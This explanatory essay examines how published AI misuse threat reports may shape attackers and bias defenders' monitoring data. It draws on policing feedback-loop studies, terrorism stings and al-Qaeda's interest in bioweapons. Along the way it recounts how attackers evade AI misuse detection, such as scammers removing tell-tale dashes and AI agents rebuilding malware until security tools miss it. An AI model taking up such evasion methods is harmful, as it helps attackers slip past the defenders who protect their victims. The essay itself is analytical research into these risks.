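# How published AI misuse threat assessments reshape attacker behavior and defender data

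## What is a public AI threat assessment, and how could it change the threat?

A public AI threat assessment is a published judgement of who might misuse artificial intelligence, how, and how serious the result would be. AI companies, security firms, governments and academic researchers all write them. The usual subjects are hacking, fraud, biological weapons and influence operations, which are covert, coordinated attempts to sway public opinion or decisions. Defenders use the assessments to decide what to monitor, but attackers can read them too.

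Threat assessments are unusual as evidence because their readers can affect the threat being assessed. If hackers read an assessment and defenders act on it, the hacking may change, and so may the records later used to check whether the assessment was right.

### Four kinds of assessment

Threat assessments come in roughly four kinds, and a reader learns something different from each.

In a capability test, testers give a model dangerous tasks and record how far it gets. Some tests also measure uplift, the extra harm or capability an attacker gains from AI compared with working without it. These tests don't show whether anyone is actually using the model this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) mentions one such test, in which OpenAI and outside security experts concluded that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, added only a little to what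 hackers could already do with public tools that did not use AI.

A forecast predicts misuse that has not happened yet, or not at scale. Forecasts often appear at the end of other kinds of documents. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) mostly describes two Chinese campaigns that got almost no engagement on social media, but it ends with a prediction that the same themes will probably stay attractive to Chinese operators and a call to watch for similar attempts. People may act on a prediction like that before anyone can check it.

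Case reports describe misuse that a company or agency has detected. They show that at least one attacker has actually done it, and usually explain how. In its 2024 report, OpenAI named five groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and listed what each had used its models for. The Russian group had mainly researched satellite communication protocols and radar imaging. Some case reports also contain indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a domain or file signature, that let others recognise the same attacker.

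A case report can't show how common the misuse is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that the company picked the most notable and novel ones. The amount of harm is often uncertain as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that seemed to be working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. Those figures came from what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify them.

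Aggregate misuse statistics are counts across many cases, so they can show how common a behaviour is, which a single case cannot. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, and found that 574 of the accounts had used the model to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail to classify, so the proportion does not directly show how the accounts Anthropic missed used the model.

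Threat assessments often combine these kinds of evidence, and the combination can look stronger than it is. In 2024 OpenAI compared its five cases with its earlier test of GPT-4 and correctly called the two consistent. The agreement is some evidence, because the test could have found dangerous abilities and the cases could have confirmed them. But it doesn't cover state hackers whom OpenAI had not found, and the more capable ones might also be better at hiding.

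### Who publishes them

OpenAI's series began on 14 February 2024 with the report on the five state-linked groups. Microsoft, which had worked with OpenAI on the investigation, published the technical details the same day. By the October 2025 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. It announced the February 2026 edition in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), saying it publishes the reports to help the industry and wider society identify and avoid such threats.

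Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the first report in the series, appeared on 23 April 2025, though Anthropic dated it March. Others followed in August and November 2025. The September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm, from hacking and scams to biological misuse and conventional weapons.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group published an analysis in January 2025 and updated it that November in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Further editions came out in February and May 2026. Google draws on activity on Gemini, its own model, and on the work of Mandiant, its incident response business, which investigates break-ins at other organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack this second source. Some of Google's cases therefore begin with a victim, whereas many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's are discovered incidents, known only because defenders were looking.

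Governments and outside researchers publish too, often about the same attackers. The FBI warned the public about a scam in which fraudsters posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money, and OpenAI later described banning accounts behind it. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI also connected a cluster of Chinese-language accounts to hackers whom the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had publicly described.

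### Descriptions that change what they describe

Social scientists call this general problem reflexivity, meaning that a description changes the thing it describes. In the classic example, from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank, which could have survived for years, fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that prompts behaviour that makes the belief come true. He contrasted this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not affect the comet's path.

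Merton worried most that, after the bank collapsed, whoever spread the rumour could cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along. He called this a "reign of error".

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes a sequence in which someone believes that a thing has a certain property, acts on that belief, and so causes the thing to acquire the property. Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misread the sequence and think their belief merely followed the facts. To tell whether a prophecy fulfilled itself, one asks what would have happened if people had believed something else, for example whether a bank would still have failed if its depositors had trusted it.

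Biggs also relaxed Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the start, because sometimes there is no clear fact to check it against. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was already violent, but one can still ask whether it would have gone home if the police had held off. Threat assessments are usually more like this case than like Merton's bank run. Few are plainly false when they appear, since somebody has probably tried most kinds of misuse at least once. It is more useful to ask whether a different warning would have led to a different threat.

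Biggs also distinguishes changes in the world from changes in somebody's perception of it, and a prophecy fulfils itself only if the world changes. Defenders who find more of a crime because they have started looking harder for it have changed the record of the crime, but the crime may be as common as before.

A prophecy can also prevent its own fulfillment, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. For threats, the relevant form is the self-defeating warning, which prompts action that prevents the event and so makes the warning look mistaken. The May 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a similar case. Criminals were planning a mass attack using a software flaw previously unknown to defenders, with attack code that Google believes they developed with AI. Google found the flaw, told the software's maker, and wrote that this "may have prevented its use".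 It is hard to be more certain, because an attack that never happens leaves little to study. Google also gave this warning privately to a single company, so the case shows how prevention can work but not that publishing a warning achieves it.

Merton's bank fails because of a falsehood, but true statements can also do damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. One kind is an attention hazard, in which pointing to an idea, even one already published, does harm because it leaves an attacker with fewer options to search through. An entirely accurate threat assessment could therefore make the threat worse, which is why people disagree about how much to publish.

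### Three routes from an assessment to the next one

An assessment could change the threat, or the evidence about it, in three ways. Attackers may learn from it or react to it. Defenders may move their monitoring towards whatever it describes. The data from that monitoring may then go into the next assessment.

Suppose an AI company publishes a report in January warning that fraudsters use its chatbot to write fake supplier invoices and send them to hospitals. Its investigators found 10 such schemes in the previous six months. There were actually 100, but nobody at the company knows that. The detection rate, which is the share of actual misuse of a given kind that defenders find, was 10%.

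Some fraudsters read the report and try hospitals for the first time. Others who already target hospitals reword their requests, bill schools instead, or switch to a rival chatbot. Such a shift to another target, method, place or tool in response to defence is called displacement. A few give up. Meanwhile, the company builds a classifier, an automated system that flags or blocks requests of a given kind, to catch requests for hospital invoices. It also reassigns two investigators from rental fraud. In July it counts again and writes its next report.

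The number of schemes it finds is the number that exist multiplied by the detection rate. Here are some of the ways July could turn out:

| What happened after January | Actual schemes | Detection rate | Schemes found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing changed | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Monitoring improved, fraudsters took no notice | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Fraudsters took up the idea, monitoring stayed the same | 400 | 10% | 40 |
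| Fraudsters took up the idea and monitoring improved | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| Most fraudsters gave up and monitoring improved | 25 | 40% | 10 |

Two of these worlds produce a count of 40, and in either one the company could truthfully announce a fourfold rise in detected schemes. But the report gave hundreds of fraudsters an idea in one world, and no fraudster read it in the other. In the last row, the warning cut fraud by three quarters, yet the count did not change.

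Suppose there were also 100 rental fraud schemes, both before and after the two investigators stopped working on them, and that the detection rate fell from 10% to 5%. In January the company had found equal numbers of hospital and rental schemes. If hospital fraud also stayed at 100 schemes, by July the company has found 40 hospital schemes and 5 rental ones, so hospital fraud looks eight times as common as rental fraud. This is a self-confirming priority, one that produces data supporting it whether or not it was right. Police crime records can go wrong in much the same way.

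So the two routes are independent. Defender data can confirm a report's priorities even if no attacker reads the report, and attackers can learn from a report even if every defender ignores it. Evidence that hackers ignore threat reports therefore would not show that the reports leave the data unaffected. When both routes operate, their effects may add up or cancel out.

AI companies' publications contain some evidence of all three routes, though its quality is uneven. One example of attackers adapting is a scam network, described by OpenAI in October 2025, that had removed the long dashes from its AI-written text. People online had spent months discussing those dashes as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI inferred that the scammers knew about the discussion. This is decent evidence that attackers adjust to public talk about detection, but the talk was general and OpenAI did not link it to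 any threat assessment.

In a more worrying case, Anthropic documented in November 2025 how a suspected state-sponsored group had used its model, Claude, to carry out largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic wrote, this way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It is unclear whether publication helped. The timing fits equally well with attackers working out an obvious method on their own as models improved, or downloading free software that now reproduces much of the set-up. Anthropic did not claim that its report was the cause. Attackers can also learn by testing defenses directly. A Russian espionage group described by Anthropic had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware, and rebuild the malware whenever they were.

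Changes in monitoring are much better documented, because the companies describe them as ordinary practice. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a cycle in which staff detect misuse, investigate it, attribute it where they can, ban the accounts, use the findings to improve classifiers and policies, and share what they learned. After finding a user who depended on Claude to write working malware, Anthropic (2025) added methods for detecting people who upload, modify or generate malware. OpenAI likewise wrote in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that each operation it disrupts helps it refine its defences.

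These effects come from the investigation, and the companies would presumably have made the same changes without publishing anything. Publication matters more for defenders elsewhere. OpenAI said Anthropic's public reporting allowed it to link an influence operation Anthropic had exposed to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Verizon included some of the findings from the 832 accounts in its 2026 report on data breaches, so they reached a wider audience of defenders.

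The same study of 832 accounts is the clearest illustration of the last route, from monitoring back into the data. Guru and colleagues scored each account for risk and found that the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledged that better detection may have contributed. They also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already broken into. This is some evidence that attackers had changed, although detection could also have shifted towards those users. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high risk scores. If the expanded classifiers work, its next count should contain more high-risk accounts even if the number of high-risk attackers stays the same.

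## How can monitoring make its own priorities look right?

In the hospital invoice example, the company moved two investigators once, and hospital fraud came to look eight times as common as rental fraud. Real organisations reassign people repeatedly, based on what they found last time. The original mistake may then persist, grow or fade, depending on how they turn findings into assignments. Researchers have studied this most closely in policing, where new crime records can change the next day's patrols.

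### Drug crime in Oakland

Some police forces use crime-forecasting software to decide where to patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, worked out where one such program, PredPol, would have sent police to look for drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug crime without using police data, they combined a national health survey, which asks people about their drug use, with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use varied little across the city, but two clusters of neighbourhoods, largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

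Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, but it would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

So far there is no loop, because the algorithm only passes on a bias already in the records. To create one, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added the extra crimes to the data for the following days. The gap in predicted crime rates between the targeted places and the rest of the city then kept growing. Because the 20% was an assumption and no officer patrolled on these forecasts, the study shows how the loop works but not how strong it is in a real city.

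Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home, so the health estimates might put drug crime in the wrong places. Lum answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. Lum's better reply is that the 20% simulation doesn't depend on the health estimates, because even perfectly representative records would have become unrepresentative once police began finding extra crime in the places the algorithm picked.

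Human analysts depend on the same records. *The Appliance of Science?* (Innes, Fielding and Cope, 2005) used qualitative evidence to examine how police analysts produce intelligence about crime. It concluded that the results are best understood as "an artefact of the data and methods used in their construction", and that people often overstate the results' objectivity. Qualitative evidence can't show how far the analysts' picture was from the truth. But the warning also applies to a company's threat assessment, because it too is an analysis of records that the company's own investigators chose to collect.

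### How the allocation rule matters

Suppose a company monitors two equally common kinds of misuse, A and B, and the number of cases it finds of each is proportional to how much it monitors it. The company happens to start with 70% of its monitoring on A, so it finds 70 cases of A for every 30 of B. If it divides each later round of monitoring in proportion to the cases found in the previous one, it will always put 70% on A. In every round, its staff can truthfully say that their priorities match the evidence.

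Now suppose the company starts with an even split, but A really is 10% more common. The first round's finds are about 52:48, so A gets 52% of the monitoring in the next round, which produces finds of about 55:45. The 10% advantage compounds each round, so after 25 rounds the ratio is 1.1²⁵, or nearly 11 to 1, and the split is about 92:8. The company is right that A is more common but greatly overestimates the difference.

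Some managers go further and concentrate on whatever looks biggest. One way to model this is to allocate monitoring in proportion to the square of the number of finds for each harm. If two harms are equally common but monitoring starts with a 70:30 split, the split becomes about 84:16 after one round and 97:3 after two. A more cautious manager might use the square root instead, and the error would then shrink with each round.

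| Monitoring follows | True frequency | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 25 rounds |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finds | Equal | 70:30 | 70:30 | 70:30 | 70:30 |
| Finds | A 10% more common | 50:50 | 52:48 | 55:45 | 92:8 |
| Square of finds | Equal | 70:30 | 84:16 | 97:3 | 100:0 |
| Square root of finds | Equal | 70:30 | 60:40 | 55:45 | 50:50 |

One formula covers all four rows. Let *r* be the ratio of monitoring on A to monitoring on B, and let A be *k* times as common as B. The ratio of finds is then *kr*, and the ratio of monitoring in the next round is (*kr*)ᵃ, where *a* is 1 for the proportional rule, 2 for the square and ½ for the square root. When the harms are equally common, an early error persists if *a* is 1, grows if *a* is larger and fades if *a* is smaller.

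The cautious square-root rule still leaves a distorted record. If A is 10% more common, the rule eventually settles on the correct split of monitoring, 1.1 to 1. But the finds settle at 1.21 to 1, because A is both more common and more closely watched. Anyone who reads the finds as a measure of frequency will think the gap is about twice as big as it is.

The number of cases found is unlikely to rise in proportion to monitoring. The tenth investigator on hospital fraud probably finds fewer new schemes than the first, because the others have already found the easy ones, and this weakens the feedback loop. A new classifier could strengthen the loop if it catches hundreds of cases that no investigator had time to look for.

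### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved similar results for a random process that depends on its history. Their model has one police officer and two regions. An urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in region A and black balls for crimes recorded in region B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the region of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour, so a region with more recorded crimes gets more visits.

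If the two regions have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles, but not necessarily at half. The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a probability distribution for shares between 0 and 1, whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With 7 red and 3 black, the final share of red averages 70%, but in about a third of runs it ends below 56% or above 84%. With 700 red and 300 black, it almost always stays within a few points of 70%. The true crime rates don't affect the outcome, so if a police force starts with a long, lopsided record, that record will stay about as lopsided.

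If the crime rates differ at all, the region with more crime eventually gets every visit. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% in region A and 11% in region B, where the officer ends up visiting only region B. This is true in the limit, but approaching the limit can take a very long time. In an urn that starts out even and keeps every ball, region B's count would have to grow about 100-billion-fold before it was ten times region A's. The company in the earlier example reached a tenfold gap in about 25 rounds because it looked only at its latest finds. An organisation that ignores old records is therefore more prone to this runaway, but also less tied to its early mistakes.

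Ensign and colleagues simulated policing in Oakland using an urn in which balls represented recorded drug incidents and determined where police went. Because PredPol trained on a limited window of recent crimes, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round. The area with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls and the runner-up with 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the police, but over 1,000 simulated days the simulation moved towards sending them all there. A third area, chosen at random, had only 7 recorded incidents, although its estimated drug use was 36% below that of the first.

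These simulations counted only discovered incidents, the ones officers found themselves. Reported incidents, such as emergency calls from residents, come in regardless of where officers are. When Ensign and colleagues gave the two kinds equal weight, the urn still settled on the wrong answer, but a much closer one. Their formula gives the busiest area about 60% of the police, compared with the correct 56.7%. As they stress, reports don't remove the feedback entirely, but an error of about three points is much smaller than the error of sending every officer to one place. The result assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much of it there is.

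The correction discounts discovered incidents according to how much time police spent looking in each region. If officers spend 90% of their time in region A and 10% in region B, it discards 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. With equal crime rates, the two regions then contribute the same number of records. Survey statisticians make an equivalent adjustment by giving more weight to people who were less likely to be sampled. With this correction, the simulated urn model converged on the true crime rates, and the PredPol algorithm fluctuated around them.

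The correction works only if officers sometimes visit every region, since no weighting can recover crimes from a place where nobody looked. It also requires a measure of search effort. Police can log their hours in each area, but an AI company that has just built a classifier for hospital invoices has no obvious equivalent.

### Victim reports and the Los Angeles trial

PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that it did not forecast drug crime. The company told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that police can enforce drug laws selectively and that it preferred more objective data. This response accepts that the loop is a real danger but denies that it applied to the product. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) makes the same point about the field in general,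 saying that most place-based tools rely mainly on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary, robbery and assault. People whose homes have been burgled can call the police whether or not a patrol was nearby, so under the urn model, too, the loop should be much weaker.

Victims' reports are biased too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crimes, then deleted some to match how often victims in each district go to the police. The forecasts included too few hotspots in districts where victims rarely report, an error inherited from the data. The simulation had no patrols, so it doesn't show whether feedback would make that error grow.

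Brantingham and colleagues used a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from the algorithm on randomly chosen days and from the department's analysts on the others. The officers did not know which. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day.

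Police made roughly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on days when the algorithm chose them as on days when analysts did, though total arrests in each division stayed the same or fell slightly. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the algorithm picking places with more crime. Arrests per crime in the boxes were about the same as on the analysts' days, or lower. The forecasts used reports of burglary and car crime, so the extra arrests did not go into the next day's map, as they would have in a system trained on arrests.

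This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make the ethnic mix of arrests worse than analysts did over those months, but weak evidence about feedback loops. The trial switched between algorithm and analysts from day to day, so any distortion that built up slowly in the crime records could have affected both. Semsar and colleagues also point out that the trial did not examine where police end up after long use of the algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with. The Markup (2021) described the study as the work of PredPol's founders, who had an obvious interest in the result, although random assignment limits how much that could have mattered.

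The trial also found an effect that works against the loop. On days when officers followed the algorithm, reported crime fell by an average of 7.4% at typical patrol levels, compared with 3.5% on the analysts' days, though the difference between the two was not statistically clear. If patrols prevent burglaries, a heavily patrolled area will produce fewer reports, and the next forecast should send fewer officers there. A patrol can therefore reduce the number of incidents reported even as it increases the number that officers discover.

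Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, with officers both discovering crimes and receiving reports. They found feedback loops in both predictive policing and ordinary hot spots policing, which uses simple statistics to send officers where past crime was highest. The predictive tools were fairer and more accurate than hot spots policing over the 300 days, but their bias grew faster. With some of the training data, the loop sent extra police to White neighbourhoods. As in the urn, the direction of the error depended on the system's initial records.

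### Forecasts that keep coming true

The company with the 70:30 split expects 70% of its next finds to be A, and the results always match. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of forecasts that influence the data later used to test them. In one example, a bank judges a borrower to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

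Let θ be a forecasting model, and let D(θ) be the data that appear once people act on its forecasts. The loss, ℓ(Z; θ), measures how wrong the model is about a single observation Z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

A stable model does at least as well as any other model on the data produced by its own use, so retraining on those data gives the same model back. This comparison is unfair to the other models, because each would have led to different data if people had used it instead. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss on the data its own use produces, and the stable and optimal models can differ.

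Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the true probability of an event always ends up one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. A forecaster who always says about 50% will be right on average, since the event happens about half the time, but the forecasts are no more useful than a coin toss. If the forecaster said 0% instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the forecast would nearly always be right, but the data from the 50% forecasts would not show this.

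In *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares the earlier paper's main title, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". In the monitoring example with equal harms and proportional allocation, every split is stable. A company that puts 20% of its monitoring on A will see its expectations confirmed as reliably as one that puts 70% there, and neither can learn from its own counts that A and B are equally common.

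Stability is also fairly easy to reach. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model close to the best available if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the loss function is well behaved. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) showed that most of these conditions aren't needed for stability itself, because common online learning methods reach it without them. If so many ways of updating end in stability, the fact that a priority has stopped changing and keeps matching the data is only weak evidence that it is right.

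### When investigators help make the plot

In the policing examples, the crimes would have happened whether or not anyone was looking for them. This is less certain in terrorism stings, where an informant or undercover agent poses as a fellow plotter and may suggest the plan or supply a fake bomb. The resulting prosecution still counts as a terrorism case like any other.

Norris (2019) reports in *Explaining the Emergence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism* that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, counterterrorism funding rose sharply, and the FBI dropped earlier restrictions on undercover work and resolved to stop plots as early as possible. Stings multiplied, and in 2009 terrorism-related arrests surged and some officials and analysts worried that American Muslims were becoming radicalised. Brooks (2011) objected in *Muslim "Homegrown" Terrorism in the United States* that changes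 in policing could raise the number of recorded incidents without any change in terrorist activity. Brooks cited figures showing that prosecutors declined 73% of cases in 2008, up from 31% in 2002, as evidence that investigators were stepping in earlier, with weaker cases.

Michael German, a former FBI agent then at the American Civil Liberties Union, added in Cato Unbound's *Incompetent Terrorists, Courageous Airline Passengers, Vengeful Wives* (2012) that the apparent rise in 2009 did not last. This supports Brooks's view that people had read too much into the surge, and it counts against a runaway loop, which should have kept the numbers climbing.

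In *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases*, Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015) made the largest attempt so far to measure how far investigators shaped terrorism cases. They collected 580 prosecutions and checked the 317 that involved an informant for 20 signs of possible entrapment. The signs were widespread, and significantly more of them appeared in the most serious cases, those with a specific plan of attack. Investigators therefore seem to have had the most influence in the cases that would alarm a reader most. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk estimated that about 9% of all jihadi prosecutions, and about 5% of those with an informant, had probably stopped a genuine threat.

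Those percentages are rough because they depend on judgements about what each defendant would have done if left alone. A narrower count by the journalist Trevor Aaronson, in BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*, found that 49 of 158 people charged after FBI stings, fewer than a third, had joined plots instigated by a provocateur under the FBI's control. The two figures are compatible, because a plot can start without the FBI and still have no chance of hurting anyone.

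Defenders of stings can reply that a person who agrees to plant a bomb for an undercover agent might well have agreed to plant one for a real terrorist. The courts have mostly accepted something like this, although Norris's *How Entrapment Still Matters* (2020) found that entrapment claims had contributed to hung juries, lighter sentences and some acquittals. But a threat assessment has to go beyond the court's question of whether a defendant was willing and estimate how many attacks are likely. As Brooks argued in Cato Unbound's *An Exaggerated Threat* (2012), that also depends on whether would-be attackers can carry one out. Many willing people may never meet anyone who could give them a working bomb.

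Ensign and colleagues' correction can't repair a count that includes plots the monitoring caused. Suppose that no one in a town would plan an attack unprompted, but every ten informants talk one resident into a plot. A town with 50 informants then records five plots, and a town with ten records one. Dividing plots by informants gives both towns a rate of one plot per ten informants, when the correct rate of unprompted plots is zero.

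## Can a public warning give attackers the idea?

A public warning can suggest a plot to anyone who reads it. The best-known evidence that this has happened comes from al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent a message about biological and chemical weapons to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. He wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly voicing concern that such weapons were simple to make.

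### The message and what came of it

The message was found by chance. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, needed to replace a laptop smashed while he was covering the war in Afghanistan. He paid $1,100 for two computers that thieves had taken from al-Qaeda's Kabul office on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell (ArtsJournal, 2004). Al-Zawahiri had been the main user of one of them.

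Part of that story depends on the seller's account, and Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* described the message only as "apparently written by" al-Zawahiri. But a US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used the computer, according to the Taipei Times (2002). Investigators also found letters near Kandahar in which a microbiologist reported to al-Zawahiri on the kind of task the message had proposed. The message is probably genuine, but it is harder to determine what it proves.

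Al-Zawahiri had just read most of a book about these weapons. He listed more books and articles for Atef to obtain, and argued that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to begin. Al-Qaeda's ruling council approved the project about three weeks later, on 7 May, and set aside $2,000 to $4,000 for it, according to a chronology in the Long War Journal (2005). The message evidently had influence inside al-Qaeda, but the council committed little money to the idea. By comparison, *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) puts al-Qaeda's spending on uranium in Sudan in the 1990s at $1.5 million.

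A group can be interested in a weapon without trying to make it, and can try without succeeding. Al-Qaeda tried to make an anthrax weapon. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, says the project's first recruit, the Pakistani microbiologist Abdur Rauf Ahmed, looked in Europe in 1999 for a strain of anthrax that causes disease. He failed to get one and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked on the project in Kandahar for some months in 2001, until the US-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory.

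In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), the biological weapons researcher Milton Leitenberg reviewed the declassified letters and the published accounts of interrogations and concluded that Sufaat had not obtained a disease-causing strain either. Al-Zawahiri had dismissed an early chemical effort as "wasted effort and money".

This is disputed. In March 2005 a presidential commission on US intelligence cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of an unnamed "Agent X", though it said questions remained about the reports' reliability. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's hunt for al-Qaeda's unconventional weapons after 2001, has said that the group acquired deadly strains but apparently had not turned them into a weapon, according to the Deccan Herald. Harmouch also writes that al-Qaeda obtained strains. The public documents support Leitenberg's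 view, while the commission relied on classified reports that outsiders can't check. Even by the more alarming account, al-Qaeda had no usable weapon at the time of the invasion.

### Who drew al-Qaeda's attention?

Al-Zawahiri did not say which enemy he meant. The usual candidate is William Cohen, then the US defense secretary. On 16 November 1997, Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

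The evidence for this link is thin. Leitenberg treats it as established, but his source is a personal communication, and the Combating Terrorism Center says only that Cohen was "possibly" the one. A photograph of Cohen with the sugar was allegedly found in Afghanistan. If so, al-Qaeda had noticed the broadcast at some point, but the photograph can't show when, or whether the broadcast made any difference.

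Journalists are another candidate. Peter Klein, a producer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, said in WNYC's *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002) that the "enemy" was Klein and every other reporter who covered bioterrorism. Klein's programme on smallpox aired in October 2000, too late to have prompted the message, but other journalists had covered the subject earlier. Al-Zawahiri may also have got the impression from the book, since he included the remark in a list of important points that he credited to it.

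George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, wrote instead that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Both accounts could be partly right, because a group might notice the attack and later learn from American warnings that imitating it was supposed to be easy.

The dates cast doubt on both, however. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector who testified against al-Qaeda, described helping bin Laden try to buy uranium in Khartoum in late 1993 or early 1994. If his testimony is accurate, which *WMD Terrorism and Bin Laden* (McCloud and Osborne, 2008) does not take for granted, al-Qaeda wanted a weapon of mass destruction before either Aum's attack or Cohen's broadcast. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* describes an internal debate in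 which members saw such weapons as a deterrent against the United States, and nuclear weapons as the most convincing deterrent. Bin Laden publicly called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, the year before the message.

None of this directly contradicts al-Zawahiri, because seeking uranium is different from seeking biological weapons. But there are signs of earlier, more closely related work. According to the Long War Journal, Abu Khabab, whom the council chose to run the new project, had already been working independently or for al-Zawahiri's Egyptian group. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2009) dates al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain anthrax from 1997. If that is right, Cohen's broadcast could not have prompted them unless they began in the last six weeks of that year.

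Al-Zawahiri was also trying to persuade his colleague Atef, a military commander. Saying that the Americans feared a weapon was a good way to win Atef's support for it, whether or not that fear was what first interested al-Zawahiri. His message is much better evidence of what he thought would impress Atef than of how al-Qaeda's interest began.

Al-Qaeda would almost certainly have wanted a way to kill very large numbers of people even if American officials and journalists had said nothing. Without their warnings, it might have turned to biological weapons later, or not at all. It might also have turned to them anyway. Mowatt-Larssen suggests in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that anthrax was probably a substitute in case al-Qaeda couldn't get a nuclear bomb.

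So the message is decent evidence that public warnings acted as an attention hazard, directing an existing ambition and perhaps speeding it up, but it isn't evidence that the warnings created that ambition.

### Did the warnings do more harm than good?

In 2005, Leitenberg called persistent exaggeration of the threat "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in provoking terrorists' interest in biological weapons. In 2009, he wrote that American discussion had "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's efforts, and that if terrorists ever succeeded with such a weapon, much of the blame would belong to the people who had kept advertising it.

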